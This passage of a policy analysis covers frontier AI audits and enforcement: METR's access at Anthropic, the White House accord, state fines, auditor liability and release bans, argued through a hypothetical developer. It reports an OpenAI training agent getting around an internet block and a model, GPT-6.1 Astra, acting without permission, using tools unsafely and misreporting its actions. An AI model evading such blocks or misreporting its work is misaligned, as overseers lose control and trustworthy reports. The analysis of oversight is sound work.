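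| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site in mid-2026 | OpenAI could redact any confidential information except the general scope and terms |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Since October 2026 | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a better rule than Illinois's, where the act does not expressly give the auditor a right to publicly object to a developer's redactions.

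METR is the only group at this level. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a middle tier of evaluators who get less access but can publish without permission, and a lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, whose members need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says outside evaluators of frontier models should be expert, independent, well informed and free to publish, a standard its lowest tier does not meet.

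Anthropic compares METR's embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. By early December, the team had been there for only seven weeks, too short a time to judge how Anthropic would react to a damaging report.

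OpenAI had promised its version of this access but not yet provided it by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, and it is unclear whether it had done so by December. A statute could have given both companies the same deadline, but it might also have led to weaker access, since legislators would probably have hesitated to require a company to give outsiders laptops and nearly unrestricted access to its internal systems. No one appears to have described the METR arrangement, or any other assessment so far, as a full AAL-2 audit.

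### The White House accord

More companies promised to accept outside scrutiny in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for unauthorized access to other systems, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each is also to hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the monitoring again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

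The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company that sets modest aims for its controls could do well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one because the accord names no body to check the auditors' work.

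At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31. The companies may therefore hire auditors before there are standards for them to apply. An auditor that helps write those standards could end up judging its own advice.

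If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors under the voluntary accord a full year before Illinois requires its first audits. The accord also covers Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. But a company that misses the deadline faces embarrassment rather than a fine. The auditors will report to the companies' own boards, and the accord's four parts do not require the findings to be published.

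Some specialists doubt that a legal duty would improve audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that a company that is only meeting a legal requirement will tend to do the minimum, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that a company runs for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. METR's experience partly supports O'Shaughnessy, because Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it more than any current state law requires. But both companies had chosen to cooperate, and Bauer-Kahan's argument is about companies that would not.

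## What happens when a developer fails the threshold or the audit

Suppose Larch's framework says it will not release a model that can guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent until a filter blocks 99 percent of such requests. In December 2028, its Illinois auditor finds that the filter was blocking only 90 percent when Larch released its newest model in February. Larch has broken its own rule, and the public is still using the model. The consequences could range from criticism in a report to an order to withdraw the model, but the state laws mostly go no further than a fine.

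### Disclosure

The finding goes first to Larch, which hired the auditor. The audit section of the Illinois act doesn't require anyone to show the finding to Larch's board. Directors are more likely to hear about the problem from employees, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to share complaints from their anonymous reporting channel with officers and directors every quarter.

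Larch then has 30 days to publish the redacted report, so the public might learn about the filter in January 2029, eleven months after the release. If the state obtains an unredacted copy, journalists can't get it through a public records request, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. The audit section gives Larch no formal appeal against the finding, but Larch can argue with the auditor before the report is final and publish a reply afterward.

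Disclosure can still cost Larch customers, and it gives the Attorney General a reason to investigate.

### A deadline for repairs

The Illinois auditor must recommend ways to improve compliance, but the audit section doesn't require Larch to adopt them. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included a repair period, mainly for the developer's benefit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the draft's three tiers of violation, based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it endangered people. For the lowest tier, such as accidentally publishing a report late, the Attorney General would have had to give the developer 30 days to fix the problem before seeking a fine. The enacted law has neither the tiers nor the repair period.

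A duty to repair would need shorter deadlines for more dangerous failures. Thirty days is reasonable for a missing document but far too long for a filter that lets through one in ten requests about nerve agents. A regulator could give Larch 72 hours to fix the filter or suspend the model. Larch could ask a judge for more time, but any suspension would stay in force in the meantime.

The law would also have to stop the developer from simply changing "99 percent" to "90 percent" in its framework. California and Illinois both allow this change. It wouldn't excuse the February release, but the developer would pass the next audit.

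### Fines

In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for a fine under these provisions. A court then decides whether Larch broke the law and how much it owes, and Larch can appeal. The process could take years. According to Mondaq, none of the three laws lets private parties, including victims, sue over the safety duties.

California's SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could break that rule without risking a fine under the act.

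Legislators have repeatedly reduced the maximum fines. According to the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Hochul announced limits of $1 million and $3 million when she signed it. Illinois set the same limits as New York, according to Latham & Watkins.

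For comparison, Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of $65 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, 30 percent for repeat offenses | 0.15%, then 0.46%, if the computing cost $1 billion |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% |
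| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.015%, then 0.046% |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.0015%, then 0.0046% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.0015%, then 0.0046% |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes and the maximum European fine in 11 days. The European Commission imposes that fine itself, after giving the company a chance to respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

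Even a small company might decide that a state fine is worth paying. Suppose that delaying the release to fix the filter would have cost Larch $10 million in sales, and Larch saw a 50 percent chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, a twentieth of the cost of waiting. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter Larch by itself. The European maximum for a company of Larch's size, about $18 million, is slightly too low.

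The state fines could add up, because SB 53 sets its limit per violation and doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court treated each day with the weak filter as a separate violation, the fines for a month could reach $30 million. Larch would argue that its single release was a single violation. A company preparing to go public might worry more about the lawsuit than the fine. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, so fines of this size evidently don't alarm them much.

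### How an audit counts in court

If someone used Larch's model in an attack, the victims could sue Larch for negligence whether or not a state had fined it. They would have to show that Larch failed to take reasonable care and that this contributed to their injuries. Under California's SB 813, in the text published by GovBuddy, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Larch could present such an audit as evidence of care, but the jury could still find Larch negligent.

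Critics object that this kind of rule shields careless companies, and the objection was strong against the bill's first version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified. The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as a defense that would fail only if the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. If Larch had held a certificate and carelessly released its model with the weak filter, the victims would probably have lost their lawsuits. Losing the certificate would have been a serious penalty because it would also have removed that defense.

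The objection is much weaker against the enacted law, which gives Larch no automatic defense. The victims can ask whether the auditor tested the filter, what Larch withheld, and whether Larch changed the model afterward. The clause also covers unfavorable audits. If the auditor warned Larch about the filter in December, Larch did nothing, and the attack came in March, the audit report could be the victims' best evidence. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make Larch liable under SB 813, but ignoring a written warning looks a lot like negligence.

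Some companies may therefore avoid voluntary audits so that no such warning exists. BSA, a software industry group, raised the opposite concern in a letter opposing the bill, arguing that giving undefined standards weight in court could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". According to Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could still shield a company, because a jury might give too much weight to an audit that used a state-recognized standard. Judges could reduce that risk by letting an audit count only for the dangers the auditor examined.

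### Penalties for auditors

An auditor who missed the weak filter, or agreed not to mention it, might face no penalty. The draft of SB 53 would have fined auditors up to $10,000 for negligence or for knowingly misstating or leaving out an important fact, but legislators dropped the fine along with the audits. The maximum fine would have been 1 percent of the roughly $1 million cost of an AAL-2 audit, so an auditor could have paid it and still profited from a false report.

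California can now remove an auditor from its registry, and after 2028 removal will bar the auditor from doing covered audits in the state. Under SB 813, it can also suspend a verification organization for false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Losing the right to audit is a bigger threat than a $10,000 penalty, but only if someone detects the bad audit.

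Victims would have trouble suing the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that accountants who carelessly audit a company are generally liable for negligence only to the client. Here the client is Larch, which would be very unlikely to sue over a lenient audit. *Bily* was about investors who lost money, though, and a court might be more sympathetic to people with physical injuries.

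Heavy penalties for auditors might lead small evaluation groups to stop auditing the riskiest models. A sensible rule would fine auditors several times their fee for knowingly false reports and suspend them only for serious or repeated carelessness.

### A bar on release or internal use

None of the three state laws sets a risk limit that a state could enforce by blocking a model. But California's Attorney General might be able to use an older law against unfair competition, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Since breaking SB 53 is unlawful, a judge could perhaps order Larch to keep its promise about the filter. The judge couldn't use SB 53 to impose a standard that Larch had never adopted.

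A judge can grant a temporary order within days and hear the company's full objections later. SB 53 provides for such orders, but only to protect whistleblowers. A covered employee who faces retaliation can ask for one, and it stays in force while the company appeals. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek court orders against developers.

The European Commission has the strongest existing power. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses.

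A law can bar releases by requiring prior approval or by letting the regulator issue stop orders. If Larch needs prior approval, a slow regulator holds up every model. With stop orders, Larch may release a model unless the regulator forbids it, so a slow review doesn't delay the release. Prior approval makes more sense for downloadable weights, because a later order can't undo their release.

Neither is fast enough for internal use. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. No agency could investigate and hold a hearing in that time. A bar on internal use would have to be written in advance, so that the developer could apply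 it immediately and an auditor could check compliance afterward.

OpenAI already has a rule of this kind. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which checks whether a model behaves as intended. But OpenAI chooses the pass mark and can change it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported its actions. It was also less likely than earlier models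 to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, according to Mint, so OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the model's tendency to overstep.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can enforce its own standard even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. No state law required the decision, which OpenAI announced a day before its annual developer conference. But outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report didn't name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

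The standard also applied only to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but the public had no common standard for comparing them.

A legal threshold would have given both companies the same published pass mark and stopped OpenAI from lowering the mark and releasing the same model a month later. But it might not have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra in the first place, because the failures OpenAI described concerned honesty and obedience, while most proposed thresholds concern help with weapons or cyberattacks, or the chance of mass death. A model could pass all of those and still mislead its users about what it had done. In that case, OpenAI's own standard would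 have been stricter than the law, and a legal pass might have made it harder for the safety staff to argue against release.

A ban on release also might not have stopped OpenAI from using the model internally. Jain said the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use.

### The dispute over binding limits

Supporters of release bans say that a threshold without one is only advice. Larch's case supports them, because the company could break its promise, pay a fine smaller than the cost of keeping that promise, and leave the model on the market. Critics reply that a ban would delay useful products, block safe models by mistake, and drive developers away.

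A delay would cost Larch less than its total revenue for that period, since it can keep selling its old model while it waits. But the old model may be less safe. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get around its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. If a regulator had held up Astra for three months, customers would have kept using Sol, which had weaker defenses but was also less capable of serious harm.

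Mistaken refusals would probably be common if most models are safe. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, two of which are over the legal limit, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. In an average year it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so half of the blocked models would be safe. If the regulator blocked only models that a second, unrelated test with the same error rates also flagged, it would wrongly block about one safe model every five or six years. But it would miss 19 percent of the dangerous models instead of 10 percent.

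One compromise is to let the first test trigger a stop order that expires after two weeks unless the regulator persuades a judge to extend it. Larch would lose two weeks if the test was wrong, and the public would have some protection while experts ran the second test. This only works if the regulator has staff who can finish the work in two weeks, and no state has yet shown that it does.

Moving its headquarters to Texas wouldn't free Larch from a Californian release bar, which weakens any threat to leave. As Mondaq points out, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, so Larch would have to give up its Californian customers. A bar on internal use would be easier to avoid, because Larch could train and use the model in another state or country and sell nothing to Californians until it was ready.

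Federal contracts could also weaken a state's bar on releasing a model. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a release bar had the same exception, California could keep Larch's model from the public but might have to let Larch supply it to the military.
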